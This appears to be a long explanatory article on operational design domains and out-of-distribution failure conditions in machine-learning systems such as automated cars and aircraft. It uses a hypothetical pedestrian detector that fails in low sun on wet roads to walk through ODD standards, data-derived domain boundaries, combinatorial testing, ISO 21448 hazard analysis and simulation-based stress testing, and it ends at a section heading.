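# Operational design domains for machine learning systems and undocumented out-of-distribution failure conditions

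## What is an operational design domain, and how does it differ from training data?

An operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which an automated system is designed to work. For a car that steers and brakes by itself, those conditions include road type, speed, weather and light. Engineers first used the term for road vehicles, and it has since spread to aviation and rail. A company that wants to deploy such a system states its ODD, and the system is approved for that ODD.

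Machine learning adds a second boundary, set by the training data. Developers can expect a model that learned to find pedestrians from example camera images to work on similar images. This boundary depends on what data they managed to collect, and nobody writes it down as a list of permitted conditions. It may not match the operational design domain, so a system can be permitted to operate in conditions that its training data barely covered.

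### Design intent and actual performance

Most definitions of operational design domain (ODD) go back to SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), known as J3016. It defines a driving feature's ODD as the operating conditions in which its maker specifically designed it to function. These can include limits on weather, place and time of day, and a requirement that certain road features be present or absent. One of SAE's examples is a vehicle that drives itself only on a military base, in daylight and at no more than 25 miles per hour. A feature works as designed only when all its conditions hold at once.

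The definition has spread beyond SAE. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), an entry in the British standards body's vocabulary, repeats it. ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021) is technically equivalent to J3016. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites a 2025 German specification, DIN DKE SPEC 99004, which uses the same phrase, "specifically designed to function", for railway AI systems.

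The word "designed" refers to what the developers intended, which the system may fail to achieve. SAE International defines the roles of driver and system by the design of the feature and "not necessarily" by how either of them performs, so a driver who stops watching the road still has the role of driver. The manufacturer likewise assigns a feature's level of automation based on its design intent, because no set of tests could settle the level conclusively. By the same reasoning, if a manufacturer designed a feature for wet roads, then wet roads are in its ODD, however badly it performs on them. The limits of an ODD may not be purely technical, since SAE notes that a manufacturer can also set them with revenue or risk management in mind.

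*Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language gloss on J3016, describes the automation level and the ODD together as a promise from the developer to the public. This seems the right way to read an ODD. Other accounts make a stronger claim. *Operational Design Domain*, an introduction from the German research organisation Fraunhofer, presents the ODD as the area in which a feature can operate safely, and counts operation outside it as unsafe. The warning about operating outside the ODD is sound, but the claim of safety within it holds only if somebody has tested the system across the whole ODD and found that it works there.

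### Who is watching

J3016 sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full). At Levels 1 and 2, the car helps with steering, speed or both, and a person is driving. *Driving Automation Definitions* counts anyone who has to pay attention as still driving. At Levels 3 to 5, the system does the driving while it is switched on. A Level 3 system needs a person ready to take over when prompted. A Level 4 system can bring the car to a safe state with no human help, but still operates only within an ODD. Level 5 has no ODD limits, apart from conditions that a human driver couldn't handle either.

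Responsibility at the edge of the ODD depends on the level of automation. With a Level 2 feature, the driver judges whether conditions still suit it and turns it off if they do not. A Level 3 system has to detect that it is about to leave its ODD and hand over early enough for the person to respond. A Level 4 system has to detect the exit and handle it alone. Fraunhofer gives the example of a car that moves to a nearby roadside parking area and waits for instructions. To do this, the system must continuously compare the conditions it encounters on the road with the declared ODD.

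None of these mechanisms help with a failure inside the ODD that the system does not detect. Suppose the camera software misses a pedestrian when the street and weather are both within the ODD. The car has not left its ODD, so the comparison with the ODD triggers nothing. An attentive driver at Level 2 may still see the person and brake. In a Level 4 car, the passengers have no duty to watch the road, and there may be no passengers. Unless another sensor detects the person, nothing prevents the error from causing a collision. With less human supervision, safety depends more on what the developers established about the ODD before the car was approved.

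### What the model learned from

The training distribution consists of the kinds of input a model learned from and their relative frequencies. An input is out-of-distribution (OOD) when it is unlike those in the training distribution. An OOD input may still lie inside the operational design domain, because OOD is defined relative to the training data.

Developers use the ODD to decide what data to collect. In *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (2023), an interview study, one practitioner described sorting camera footage by the categories in the ODD to see what was missing, and then collecting more. Another said that some data required by the ODD, such as images of animals, are very hard to get, because engineers have to search their recordings for the few frames that contain an animal and send those for labelling before the model can learn from them. Hodge, Paterson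 and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, observe that in safety-critical work certain examples may be too expensive or too dangerous to collect at all.

An ODD also differs from training data in form. People describe an ODD in terms such as weather, road features and types of traffic, whereas a neural network receives pixels or the point clouds that a laser scanner produces. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) treats these as two conceptually different distributions. An ODD may simply list "rain", for example, but drizzle at noon and a downpour at dusk under street lamps look very different on camera. A developer with thousands of images of only the drizzle can truthfully report that the training data include rain.

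The same researchers distinguish the population, which is everything the system could meet in its target domain, from the sample, which is the data developers have in their training, validation and test sets. Because the test set is part of the sample, testing often fails to expose a gap between the sample and the population. Developers usually assume that training data, test data and the inputs met in use all come from one distribution, which Hodge and colleagues call the closed-world assumption. If developers collected all their images during a dry summer, their test images will also show dry conditions, and a high score on them is no evidence of how the system will perform in a wet October.

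The assumption can break through covariate shift, in which the frequency of inputs, p(x), changes while the relation between an input and its correct label, p(y|x), stays the same. For example, developers might train a vision model on daytime images and deploy it at night. The images look different, but the correct label for a pedestrian is still "pedestrian".

In a narrow enough setting, developers can close the gap by writing the ODD in terms of the data. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* describes an image task in which domain experts set limits on brightness, on rotation (30 degrees either way) and on how far the piece may shift within the picture (5 millimetres). A developer can collect examples from across those ranges and check whether each new image falls within them. This is not possible on public roads. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine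 Learning* (2026) explains that in most cases engineers use machine learning precisely because they cannot fully specify the domain and can only supply examples. The limits they set for the whole vehicle therefore do not always match the limits that matter to the model inside it.

*Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (2023) offers a partial answer for aviation. It proposes that engineers pass part of the operating domain down to each layer of a system, including the learned part, and refine it as they go, so that each layer has its own ODD. Someone then has to consider the model's inputs separately from the aircraft's route and weather. But the paper defines a layer's ODD as the portion of the domain in which the layer "should properly function", which is again a statement about intent.

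### Four combinations

An input can be inside or outside the ODD, and inside or outside the training distribution. The table gives an example of each combination for a car whose ODD is European roads in daylight and whose camera has to read traffic signs. The rare sign and the Chinese sign come from Hodge and colleagues.

| | Inside the training distribution | Outside the training distribution |
|---|---|---|
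| **Inside the ODD** | A common European stop sign on a clear afternoon | A rare European sign that appears in very few training images |
| **Outside the ODD** | A common stop sign at night, when the developers trained on night images but restricted the feature to daylight | A Chinese traffic sign |

Models can still make errors on a common sign in daylight, the situation people have in mind when they quote a test score. Hodge and colleagues describe a sign that was in the training images but that the model failed to learn because the developers had tuned the training for the best overall score. They also count this as out-of-distribution with respect to the model. Calling it a fault in learning is probably clearer, since collecting more pictures of the sign may not fix it.

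With the stop sign at night, the owner loses some convenience. The model might read the sign perfectly well, but the car is not approved to drive itself at that hour and should not do so. The Chinese sign is a serious hazard for the model, but the system can manage it because the car's location is enough to show that it has left Europe, and the feature should refuse to engage.

The rare European sign is the dangerous case because the ODD allows the car to operate where the sign appears, but the developers gave the model almost no data from which to learn it. The car is in a permitted place at a permitted time, and every other condition in the ODD holds. A check of the ODD therefore finds nothing wrong, and a passenger who has read the manual has every reason to trust the car.

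An out-of-distribution input does not always cause an error. Models are meant to generalise, or give correct answers to inputs that were not among their training examples, and good models often do. But people assume that a model has generalised inside its ODD, and there may be little evidence either way for conditions that the training data covers thinly.

A short formula shows what is at stake. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, treats a model as a function f from a set of possible inputs X to answers, and the ODD as the description of X. Counting every wrong answer as a failure, the probability of failure is

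$$\Pr(f(x) \neq y) = \sum_{x \in X} \mathbf{1}_f(x)\,\Pr\nolimits_X(x)$$

Here y is the correct answer for input x. The term **1**<sub>f</sub>(x) equals 1 if the model gets x wrong and 0 if it gets x right, and Pr<sub>X</sub>(x) is how often x occurs. The result depends on frequencies as well as errors, so a list of permitted conditions is not enough to calculate it. Pai considers a careful account of those frequencies a key part of defining the ODD. His example is an aircraft camera that looks for "No Entry" signs while the aircraft taxis. He starts from a tolerated failure rate of 4 in 10,000 flights for missed signs, and halves it because he assumes an average of two signs per four-hour flight. A different assumption about how often signs appear would change the target the camera has to meet.

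Pai also points out that a model which no longer learns in use is deterministic, so it gives the same answer, right or wrong, whenever it receives the identical input. If a gap in the training data leaves a pedestrian detector with a blind spot, every car that runs the same model has that blind spot from the first day, whereas brakes wear out in one car at a time.

### A detector, low sun and a wet road

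Suppose a company builds a pedestrian detector for an automated car. In testing, the detector finds 98% of pedestrians overall, but only 71% when the sun is low and the road is wet.

Low sun and wet roads each appeared often enough in the training data, but almost never together. They appear together in 1.5% of the test images, too few to affect the overall figure much. In a rainy, high-latitude city, that combination could be much more common on winter afternoons, when children are walking home.

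The ODD permits low sun and wet roads and doesn't exclude the combination, so a car that meets both at once is inside its ODD but outside its training distribution, as with the rare sign. Low sun on a wet road is a failure condition for this detector, meaning a circumstance that someone can describe and in which the error rate is unacceptably high.

Before the detector reaches a street, the developer's staff build, train and test it. A separate risk team then assesses the system and approves or refuses its deployment, based on an approval document that sets out the evidence and the stated limits of use. If the team approves, it accepts the residual risk, which is the risk that remains once all the safeguards are in place.

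In safety-critical engineering, the evidence usually takes the form of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in stated conditions. Hodge and colleagues describe how engineers build one for a learned component such as a pedestrian detector. The engineers begin with the safety requirements for the whole vehicle, work out how the detector could contribute to a hazard, and derive requirements for the detector. Testers who are independent of the developers check the model against those requirements. If it does not meet them, the developers collect more data or revise the requirements. Someone must approve the finished safety case before deployment, and engineers must keep it up to date for as long as the system is in service.

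The detector could still pass this sensible process if the requirement were to find 97% of pedestrians across the ODD, even though the testers had followed the process exactly. Somebody on the developer's side has seen the 71% figure, perhaps in a spreadsheet or a bug report. If the approval document omits or obscures it, the company has an undocumented failure condition, and the risk team accepts a residual risk without knowing its size. The problem is how such a finding gets lost between the people who measured it and the people who decide, and how to make sure it reaches them.

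## How is an operational design domain written so that it can be checked?

The company with the pedestrian detector could act on its 71% figure by excluding low sun on a wet road from the ODD. To do that, it needs an ODD precise enough for a person or a program to decide whether a situation lies inside it. Prose descriptions are rarely that precise. For example, two readers could reasonably disagree about whether "suitable for city streets in normal weather" includes drizzle.

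Standards bodies first agreed on a list of attributes, so that descriptions would not leave out things like the road surface. They then worked on a file format that software can read.

### From a checklist to a file

The list comes from a British specification, PAS 1883. *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)* (Khastgir, 2020), by the specification's technical author, divides a vehicle's surroundings into three groups. Scenery is everything that does not move, such as roads and traffic lights. Environmental conditions are the weather and the state of the atmosphere. Dynamic elements are the things that move, including the automated vehicle itself. Each group has subdivisions. Scenery, for example, includes the drivable area, which has a type, a geometry, lanes, signs, edges and a surface. The specification also gives units, such as millimetres per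 hour for rain and oktas for cloud cover.

Under one of Khastgir's rules, anyone who uses a general category from the list in an ODD also commits to everything beneath that category. A company that writes only "rain" has therefore committed to every kind of rain, including a downpour at dusk, which its cameras may never have recorded.

BSI withdrew its 2020 specification, PAS 1883, in March 2025. ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2023), better known as ISO 34503, now sets the international requirements for the attribute list and for the format of an ODD that uses it. BSI now uses the number PAS 1883 for a guide to applying the ISO standard. The guide, *PAS 1883 Operational design domain*, adds detailed examples of how to describe wind and rain that vary over space and time. Neither document covers basic test procedures for the attributes.

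ASAM (2025), an association of carmakers, suppliers and toolmakers, released version 1.0.0 of the OpenODD file format in April 2025. ASAM's *Automotive Industry Insights* dates the concept paper to November 2021. An engineer can write an ODD as a spreadsheet, in YAML (a plain-text format for structured data) or in the language ASAM uses for test scenarios, and can convert it between these forms. At an ASAM seminar in 2026, Andreas Richter of Volkswagen's commercial vehicle arm described the introduction of OpenODD at MOIA America, the group's self-driving affiliate, according to Autonomous Vehicle International.

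In the concept paper, ASAM asked for a format that places every situation, including fuzzy cases, either inside or outside the ODD. The writer also has to choose between permissive mode, which includes everything the ODD does not mention, and restrictive mode, which excludes it. ASAM illustrates the danger of permissive mode with lane width. A permissive ODD that omits it implies that the car can handle a lane 1.5 metres wide, which few ordinary cars could. For a learned component, restrictive mode looks like the better default, since the conditions a writer forgets to list are often ones the data collectors also forgot.

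Software can analyze an ODD once it is written as a file. *VeriODD* (Rafie, Schindler and Rausch, 2025) translates a YAML ODD into the input language of Z3, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of logical conditions. A reviewer could use such a tool to check whether the ODD allows any situation in which the sun is below 15 degrees and the road is wet. But the solver uses only the text of the ODD, so its answer would not show that the detector works badly in those conditions.

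### Why separate ranges leave the failure in

A short ODD for the pedestrian detector might read like this:

| Attribute | Permitted values |
|---|---|
| Road type | Urban streets |
| Vehicle speed | Up to 50 km/h |
| Sun elevation | 0 to 60 degrees above the horizon |
| Rainfall | Up to 5 mm per hour |
| Road surface | Dry or wet, without snow, ice or standing water |

Every row is measurable, so a program could check it. A car travelling at 30 km/h on an urban street just after a shower, with the sun 8 degrees above the horizon, satisfies every row and is therefore inside the ODD. But the detector misses 29% of pedestrians in those conditions.

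Adjusting the individual rows cannot remove that spot without removing others. If S is the set of permitted sun elevations and W the set of permitted road surfaces, the table permits every pair in S × W. With the sun either low or high and the road either dry or wet, there are four pairs. The company needs to permit exactly three of them, but separate rows can permit only one, two or all four.

It could raise the minimum sun elevation to 15 degrees. At the latitude of Edinburgh the midwinter sun climbs only about 11 degrees at noon, so the feature would be unavailable all day, on dry roads too. Or it could prohibit wet roads, and lose every summer shower. The remedy is a rule that mentions both attributes. In the style of one syntax from ASAM's concept paper, it would look roughly like this:

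```
UNSUITABLE urban_street
  WHEN (sun_elevation < 15 deg) AND (road_surface = wet)
```

The standards allow rules that link one attribute to another but don't require them. Khastgir gives the example of a vehicle that may drive at 70 mph in the dry but only 40 mph in rain, in a note explaining that attributes may depend on one another. A company can follow PAS 1883 with only a table of separate ranges. The layout of the list may make this more likely, because sunlight is under environmental conditions and the road surface is under scenery, and an engineer who fills in one branch at a time has no particular reason to compare them.

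Writing the rule also takes more knowledge than writing the table. Somebody has to know that the combination fails, and roughly where "low" begins.

### What aviation engineers ask of the data

The aviation proposal, *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, accounts for relations between parameters from the start. It defines an ODD by its parameters, their permitted ranges and, where relevant, how often the values occur. The parameters describe the environment, the aircraft's operation and the health of its systems, such as whether the model has to cope with a failed sensor. Together the ranges form a box with one dimension per parameter, and the actual ODD is usually only part of that box.

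The worked example is a model used during take-off. Its two parameters are altitude and Mach number (speed as a fraction of the speed of sound). The table shows what each part of the description implies for the training data.

| Part of the ODD | Take-off example | What the training data need |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | Altitude and Mach number | A value of each for every record |
| Ranges | −1,300 to 15,000 feet, Mach 0 to 0.4 | Examples out to the limits, where the model must still behave correctly |
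| Distribution | How often take-offs happen at each altitude and speed | Frequencies that represent real operation |
| Relations | No take-off from a standstill at 15,000 feet, because no runway is that high | Examples from corners of the box that can occur, none from corners that cannot |

The engineers departed from these ranges for the model itself because there is too little take-off data from below sea level to train on. The model's own ODD begins at 0 feet, and the component around it must keep lower altitudes from reaching the model. A carmaker could do the same if it first noticed that it had little data for low sun on wet streets. It could stop using the camera model in those conditions and have the rest of the car cope by other means, perhaps radar or a much lower speed.

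In aviation terms, low sun on a wet road is near a feasible corner, where two parameters approach their limits together and the combination does occur. The scheme requires the system to behave correctly at such corners.

An ODD is harder to check when it omits a relevant parameter. The proposal uses the term "novelty" for data that fall inside the ODD as written but would have fallen outside it if the engineers had included one more parameter. In the take-off example, the missing parameter is air temperature. In warmer air than the training data came from, the model responds to Mach 0.3 at 14,000 feet as it should respond to Mach 0.225. Both values are in range, so a range check does not detect the error. Runtime monitoring may not help either, because if engineers knew which quantity to monitor, they would already have made it a parameter.

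The short ODD for the pedestrian detector has this kind of gap, because it gives the sun's elevation but not its direction relative to the camera, and glare depends on both. The 71% could be an average of 97% with the sun behind the car and 45% with the sun ahead. A rule based on elevation would then shut the feature down on many streets where it works well, and the measured failure rate would be too low for streets where the sun is ahead.

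### Drawing the boundary from recorded data

Experts usually write an ODD early in development, when they may be unable to state all the relations for something like weather. In *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026), Christensen, Köster and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center instead construct the ODD from recorded operating conditions.

Their method starts with records of conditions that somebody has labeled as inside or outside the ODD. They call the outside conditions out-of-distribution, which is narrower than the term's usual meaning because it depends on the label rather than on similarity to the training data. They set aside some of the inside records for later and remove duplicates from the rest, so that a condition recorded a thousand times has no more influence on the shape than one recorded once.

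Each remaining record becomes an anchor point, x<sub>i</sub>. Around it they place a kernel, a smooth bump that equals 1 at the anchor and falls towards 0 with distance:

$$\alpha_i(x) = \exp\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}(x - x_i)^{\top}\Sigma_i^{-1}(x - x_i)\right)$$

Here x is the operating condition being checked, written as a list of numbers such as sun elevation and water depth. The matrix Σ<sub>i</sub> sets how far the bump extends in each dimension. The method calculates it from the distance between the anchor and its nearest neighbour, so anchors in well-covered regions get wide bumps that bridge the gaps, and isolated anchors get narrow ones. Christensen and colleagues keep the number of settings small by assuming that parameters vary independently near an anchor.

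The bumps combine into a single score, the affinity:

$$\alpha(x) = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{N}\left(1 - \alpha_i(x)\right)$$

If two anchors give a condition scores of 0.6 and 0.5 and the others give it scores near zero, its affinity is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.8. Several moderately close records can therefore bring a condition into the ODD even when none would alone.

The algorithm next adjusts for the records known to be outside the ODD, whose affinity must not exceed a small limit, ξ. It finds the outside record with the highest affinity, shrinks the bump that contributes most to that affinity, and repeats until no outside record exceeds the limit. The engineers decide in advance what share of valid conditions they are willing to exclude by mistake, then use the inside records held back at the start to set a matching threshold, ζ. A condition is in the ODD if α(x) ≥ ζ. The guarantee on the share excluded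 by mistake holds only if future conditions come from the same source as the held-back records.

Because the boundary follows the data, it can exclude part of one corner, which a table of ranges cannot do. Christensen and colleagues compared their method with a convex hull, the tightest shape without dents that encloses all the anchors. On an artificial banana-shaped ODD, the overlap between the true and estimated regions (their shared area divided by their combined area) was 0.775 for their method and 0.338 for the hull. The method differed only slightly from stronger statistical methods. Its ranking accuracy on the two-dimensional shapes stayed within about 0.015 of the best competitor's, so repeatability and openness to inspection are stronger reasons to use it than accuracy.

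They also tested the kernel method on two prototype components of an aircraft collision-avoidance system whose true ODD they already knew. More than 99% of the test conditions that the method placed inside the ODD belonged there. But at the calibrated threshold it recovered only 59% of the valid test conditions for the vertical component and 46% for the horizontal one, because the recorded flights did not cover large parts of the permitted region. In another test, they removed a region from the vertical component's data and measured how much of it each method wrongly admitted. The convex hull admitted 55% of the points there, while the kernel method admitted 4.2% on its own and 0.55% when given the region's records as examples to exclude.

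That last result matters for the pedestrian detector. Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that their ODD reflects where data are dense, and that unsafe conditions present in the data stay inside it. The company has some recordings of low sun on wet roads, and each would become an anchor. The method would probably draw the boundary around at least part of the failure condition and count it as covered. It would exclude the whole condition only if someone who had seen the 71% figure labelled those recordings as outside the ODD, so the knowledge would still have to come from a person, as it does with a handwritten rule.

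The researchers also did not test what happens when records are mislabeled or when conditions change between development and use. More dimensions make the result fragile, and a street has far more than the five parameters used in one thinly sampled test. In that test, with a fixed threshold, overlap with the true ODD was at most 0.03 under the default setting for bump width and reached 0.59 under another.

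### Counting the combinations

Suppose the company describes its ODD with eight attributes and divides each into four levels, for example sun elevations of 0 to 15, 15 to 30, 30 to 45 and 45 to 60 degrees. This gives 4<sup>8</sup>, or 65,536, complete combinations. The company could not test them all on a track, and even simulating them would be a large job when each combination needs many repetitions.

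Testers can cover every pair of attribute levels instead of every full combination. Eight attributes with four levels each form 28 pairs of attributes, and each pair has 16 combinations of levels, for a total of 448. Each test sets all eight attributes, so it covers 28 of these combinations, and 32 tests can be chosen to cover all 448 exactly twice. Low sun with a wet road is one of the 448, so a pairwise plan will include it, while a plan that varies one attribute at a time may miss it.

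However, a test plan can include a combination without testing it enough to measure how well the detector performs. If the two tests that contain the pair each involve one pedestrian, and the results are independent, the detector has about a 50% chance (0.71 × 0.71) of finding both. The company could then complete the plan without seeing a problem. With 100 pedestrians in that condition, it should expect about 29 misses, compared with 2 at the overall detection rate of 98%, which is a clear difference.

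A plan of 32 tests can miss a failure that needs three attributes at once. For example, the detector might fail only when the sun is low, the road is wet and the pedestrian wears dark clothes. Any three attributes have 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 combinations of levels, and 32 tests can contain at most half of them. Covering every triple takes at least 64 tests, and in practice more. Even a plan that covers every triple can miss a failure that needs four attributes.

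The calculation also depends on where the boundaries between levels are set. If the lowest band of sun elevation ran from 0 to 30 degrees and the tester picked 25, the tester would record "low sun, wet road" as covered without ever producing the glare. One established approach for road vehicles is to divide the ODD into small pieces, called micro-ODDs, and tie each to its own validation tests. Failure rates can then be measured for each piece instead of only averaged over the whole ODD. Deciding which pieces are worth that effort is part of the search for failure conditions.

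### Domains for general AI systems

Some AI systems have no road or flight envelope to describe. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023), written for the security company Trail of Bits, proposed ODDs for AI in general, including models that accept many kinds of input and serve many purposes. Khlaaf argues that nobody can assess the risk of such a model in the abstract, because it has too many possible applications. Aviation regulators certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements, not a "generic" vehicle. By analogy, a developer should state an intended use, assess the model for that use, and repeat both steps for each further use.

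Khlaaf's taxonomy has five categories. The first is the application, such as law or human health. The second is the people involved, including end users, workers who label data and people whom the data describe. The third, which she calls the "vector", is the part of the system through which harm could arise, such as a sensor, the training data or a programming interface. The last two are protected characteristics, such as age, disability and race, and assets, such as computing power and money. Assessors go through every category, including those that seem harmless, list the hazards, and rate each one by severity and probability.

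The taxonomy helps find hazards, but it lacks much of what makes a driving ODD checkable. "Human health" has no range or unit, and a program could not easily decide whether a question about sleep falls within it. Several categories also describe who might be harmed or what an attacker might want, which are not operating conditions in SAE's sense. A developer who adopted the taxonomy would still have to write the limits, for example that a model summarises discharge letters in English for adult patients. Khlaaf expects users to refine the categories for their own field and leaves estimating probabilities to future research.

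A list of attributes is hard to complete when the surroundings are open-ended. ASAM's concept paper acknowledges that, even for roads, nobody can specify every aspect of the world beforehand, so an ODD can be complete only relative to a chosen set of attributes. A writer can mark every listed attribute as inside or outside the ODD and still omit the one that matters. The problem is surely worse for a general-purpose model, because its users keep inventing new tasks. The list still has some use, because a restrictive ODD excludes whatever its author failed to foresee, provided that somebody can recognise it when it occurs.

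Ryan and McDermid's *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, a position paper from the University of York, raises a different objection, that even a thorough ODD leaves open the gap between human descriptions and a neural network's numerical inputs. The paper shows a picture of street art on a building, which an image model labelled as a bus. No weather or road attribute would have predicted that error, and fog, which makes driving harder for people, need not affect a model in the same way. The paper says that more detail in the ODD and more data may "plug a few more holes" but may also give engineers false confidence.

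Ryan and McDermid would use the human ODD to design the model, then examine the trained model to find the domain in which it actually works, and feed the gaps back into the safety analysis. They would train the model further only if a gap posed a severe risk and the engineers had no better way to deal with it. They admit that they do not know how feasible this is, because somebody has to translate the model's internal representation into conditions that a safety engineer can use. Low sun on a wet road is an easy case because it can be described in ordinary words and fits on one line of an ODD. But that line applies to only one version of the detector. Each retraining can shift the domain in which the model works, so the company would have to measure it again before relying on the old boundary.

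## How do developers find the conditions in which a model fails?

The company can exclude low sun on a wet road only after someone discovers that the detector fails there. Carmakers' main guide to finding such conditions is the standard ISO 21448, published in 2022. It covers the "safety of the intended functionality", or SOTIF, which concerns systems that work as built but are not good enough for the situation. A separate standard, ISO 26262, covers faults in electronics and software. ISO 21448 applies when the pedestrian detector misses someone in the glare, because no part has broken and the software has run as written.

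### Known and unknown hazards

ISO calls a weakness in a system's specification or performance a functional insufficiency. A triggering condition is the specific condition in a scenario that turns the weakness into a hazard. The detector's poor performance in glare is a functional insufficiency, and low sun on a wet road is the triggering condition. A failure condition of the detector need not be a triggering condition for the whole car, because a radar might detect the person the camera missed.

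The standard sorts the scenarios inside an ODD into four numbered areas. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (Patel, Jung and Khatun, 2025) lists them as follows. The examples are for the pedestrian detector.

| Area | Scenarios | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Known, not hazardous | A dry street at noon |
| 2 | Known, hazardous | Low sun on a wet road, after somebody has measured the 71% |
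| 3 | Unknown, hazardous | Low sun on a wet road, before anybody has looked |
| 4 | Unknown, not hazardous | A street with red asphalt, which nobody has tested but the detector handles well |

Developers try to reduce the risk from scenarios in Area 2 (known and unsafe) and Area 3 (unknown and unsafe). Finding a triggering condition moves the scenario from Area 3 to Area 2. Developers can then improve the system, restrict its use or have it hand control to a driver. If that works, the scenario moves to Area 1 (known and safe). Nobody can prove that Area 3 is empty. ASAM's *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD* describes the aim as a sufficiently low likelihood of encountering further unknown, unsafe scenarios.

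In a 2021 draft of the standard, ISO notes that an insufficiency of specification can be known or unknown at a given point in the system's life, but does not specify to whom. If an engineer has the 71% figure in a spreadsheet and the risk team has never seen it, the same condition is in Area 2 for the engineer and Area 3 for the risk team.

### Why the average looks good

Labels are usually coarser than the differences that affect a model's accuracy. Every person in the company's images has the label "pedestrian", whether the sun is behind the camera or behind the person, leaving only a silhouette. Researchers call this hidden stratification. A labelled class contains subgroups that nobody has named, and a score for the class averages over them.

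Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, write the average as a sum of two parts:

$$\text{Acc} = (1 - B)\,\text{Acc}_{\text{sup}} + B\,\text{Acc}_{\text{blind}}$$

Here B is the share of use that falls in states with too few training examples, Acc<sub>blind</sub> is the accuracy in those states, and Acc<sub>sup</sub> is the accuracy everywhere else. For the pedestrian detector, suppose low sun on a wet road is the only such state. Then B is 1.5%, and detection rates of 71% in that state and 98.4% elsewhere give 98.0% overall. The detector could miss nine in ten pedestrians in low sun on a wet road and still meet its 97% requirement.

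Underspecification makes the average even less informative. The training data and test score do not determine which model the developers end up with, because two training runs that differ only in their random starting values can score about the same and behave differently where data are thin. Suppose a second run finds 98.8% of pedestrians in ordinary conditions but only 55% in low sun on a wet road. Its overall rate is 98.1%, slightly better than the first run's 98.0%, so a team that chooses by overall rate will choose the more dangerous model.

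### Asking experts

Engineers can look for triggering conditions before they have a working model. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) describes this process in ISO 21448. Analysts start from the specification and list the ways the vehicle could behave dangerously. They drop a behaviour only if each hazard it creates is generally controllable or harmless. For each remaining behaviour, they search for insufficiencies in the system and the conditions that would trigger them.

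The standard's example is automatic emergency braking. A false alarm could make the car brake for no reason, and the car behind could hit it. People cannot generally control that hazard and it can cause harm, so the analysts keep it in the analysis and look for what might cause a false alarm. They do not limit the hazard analysis to the ODD.

ISO's 2021 draft also has an annex on System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which gives the search more structure. Analysts draw the system as a set of control loops and list the commands that would be unsafe if the system issued them, left them out or timed them badly. They then ask how each unsafe case could come about. In the automated car, one unsafe omission is failing to brake for a person crossing the road. The planning software might fail to brake because it has no record of the person, perhaps because the camera was facing low sun reflected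 off water.

Data can add to the conditions that experts propose. In earlier work, experts drew a network linking triggering conditions to perception errors, and an algorithm estimated the probabilities from recorded scenes. *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving* (2023) adds a statistical test for triggering conditions the experts left out. At a 5% significance level, chance alone should make about 50 of 1,000 scenes look inconsistent with the network. If 90 look inconsistent, the method attributes the excess to a missing triggering condition and adds one to the network.

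Experts can identify only the failure conditions they think of, and they tend to think of conditions that are difficult for people. Few would have listed street art, which one image model labelled as a bus. Reviewing combinations of conditions is also slow. At five minutes each, an expert would need 37 hours for the 448 pairs in the company's eight-attribute ODD and about 300 hours for the 3,584 triples. An expert who correctly suspects that the detector does badly in low sun on a wet road still cannot say whether it misses 3% or 30% of the people there.

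### Searching in simulation

In simulation, an algorithm can run far more scenarios than a person could review. A reasonably good system rarely fails in random scenarios, so most of those runs are wasted. A search that looks only for failures turns up unrealistic scenarios, such as a pedestrian who sprints at 40 km/h from behind a van.

Adaptive stress testing, which researchers first developed for aircraft collision-avoidance systems, looks for the likeliest path to failure. Engineers supply a simulator, a definition of failure and a probability for each disturbance that the surroundings might produce. At every time step t, the search algorithm picks a disturbance x<sub>t</sub>, such as a change in the pedestrian's speed or some noise in the camera image. Its objective is

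$$\max_{x_1,\dots,x_T}\ \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(x_t \mid s_t) \quad \text{subject to} \quad s_T \in E$$

where s<sub>t</sub> is the state of the simulation at time t and E is the set of failures, such as a collision. In practice, the algorithm adds up the logarithms of the probabilities and takes a large penalty whenever a run ends without a failure. The penalty is smaller if the run came close to one. After each run, the algorithm uses the score to choose better disturbances for the next.

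Suppose the company lets the search vary the weather as well as the pedestrian's movements. In one collision, the pedestrian makes three sudden moves, each with a probability of 0.01, so the path has a probability of one in a million. In another, the sun is low (0.1), the road is wet (0.15) and the detector loses an ordinary pedestrian for long enough to cause a collision (0.02). That path has a probability of 0.0003, 300 times higher, so adaptive stress testing would rank it above the first.

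Other searches vary the layout of a scene. In *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026), a text file describes each layout, the Unity game engine runs it, and a score shows whether the navigation software broke its safety limits. The framework labels any layout that causes a violation an Area 3 scenario, although Area 2 would be the better label because the hazard is known once the framework has found it. The framework also stores the layout with its results so that a safety case can cite both.

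That framework describes scenes with a grid of symbolic coordinates instead of fully rendered images. It suits scenes with narrow passages, clutter and people hidden behind objects. It would probably not find the company's problem, which depends on how light reflects from water into a lens. All simulation has this limitation in some form, because a search cannot find a failure that the simulator does not reproduce.

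Adaptive stress testing also depends on the probabilities that engineers give it. If they treat low sun and wet roads as independent in a city where rain often clears just before sunset, the search will underestimate how likely the two are to occur together. The search returns one likely path to failure at a time, and repeated runs may return variations on the same failure. The probability of that path is not the system's failure rate, since many other paths may end in a collision.

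### Grouping the errors

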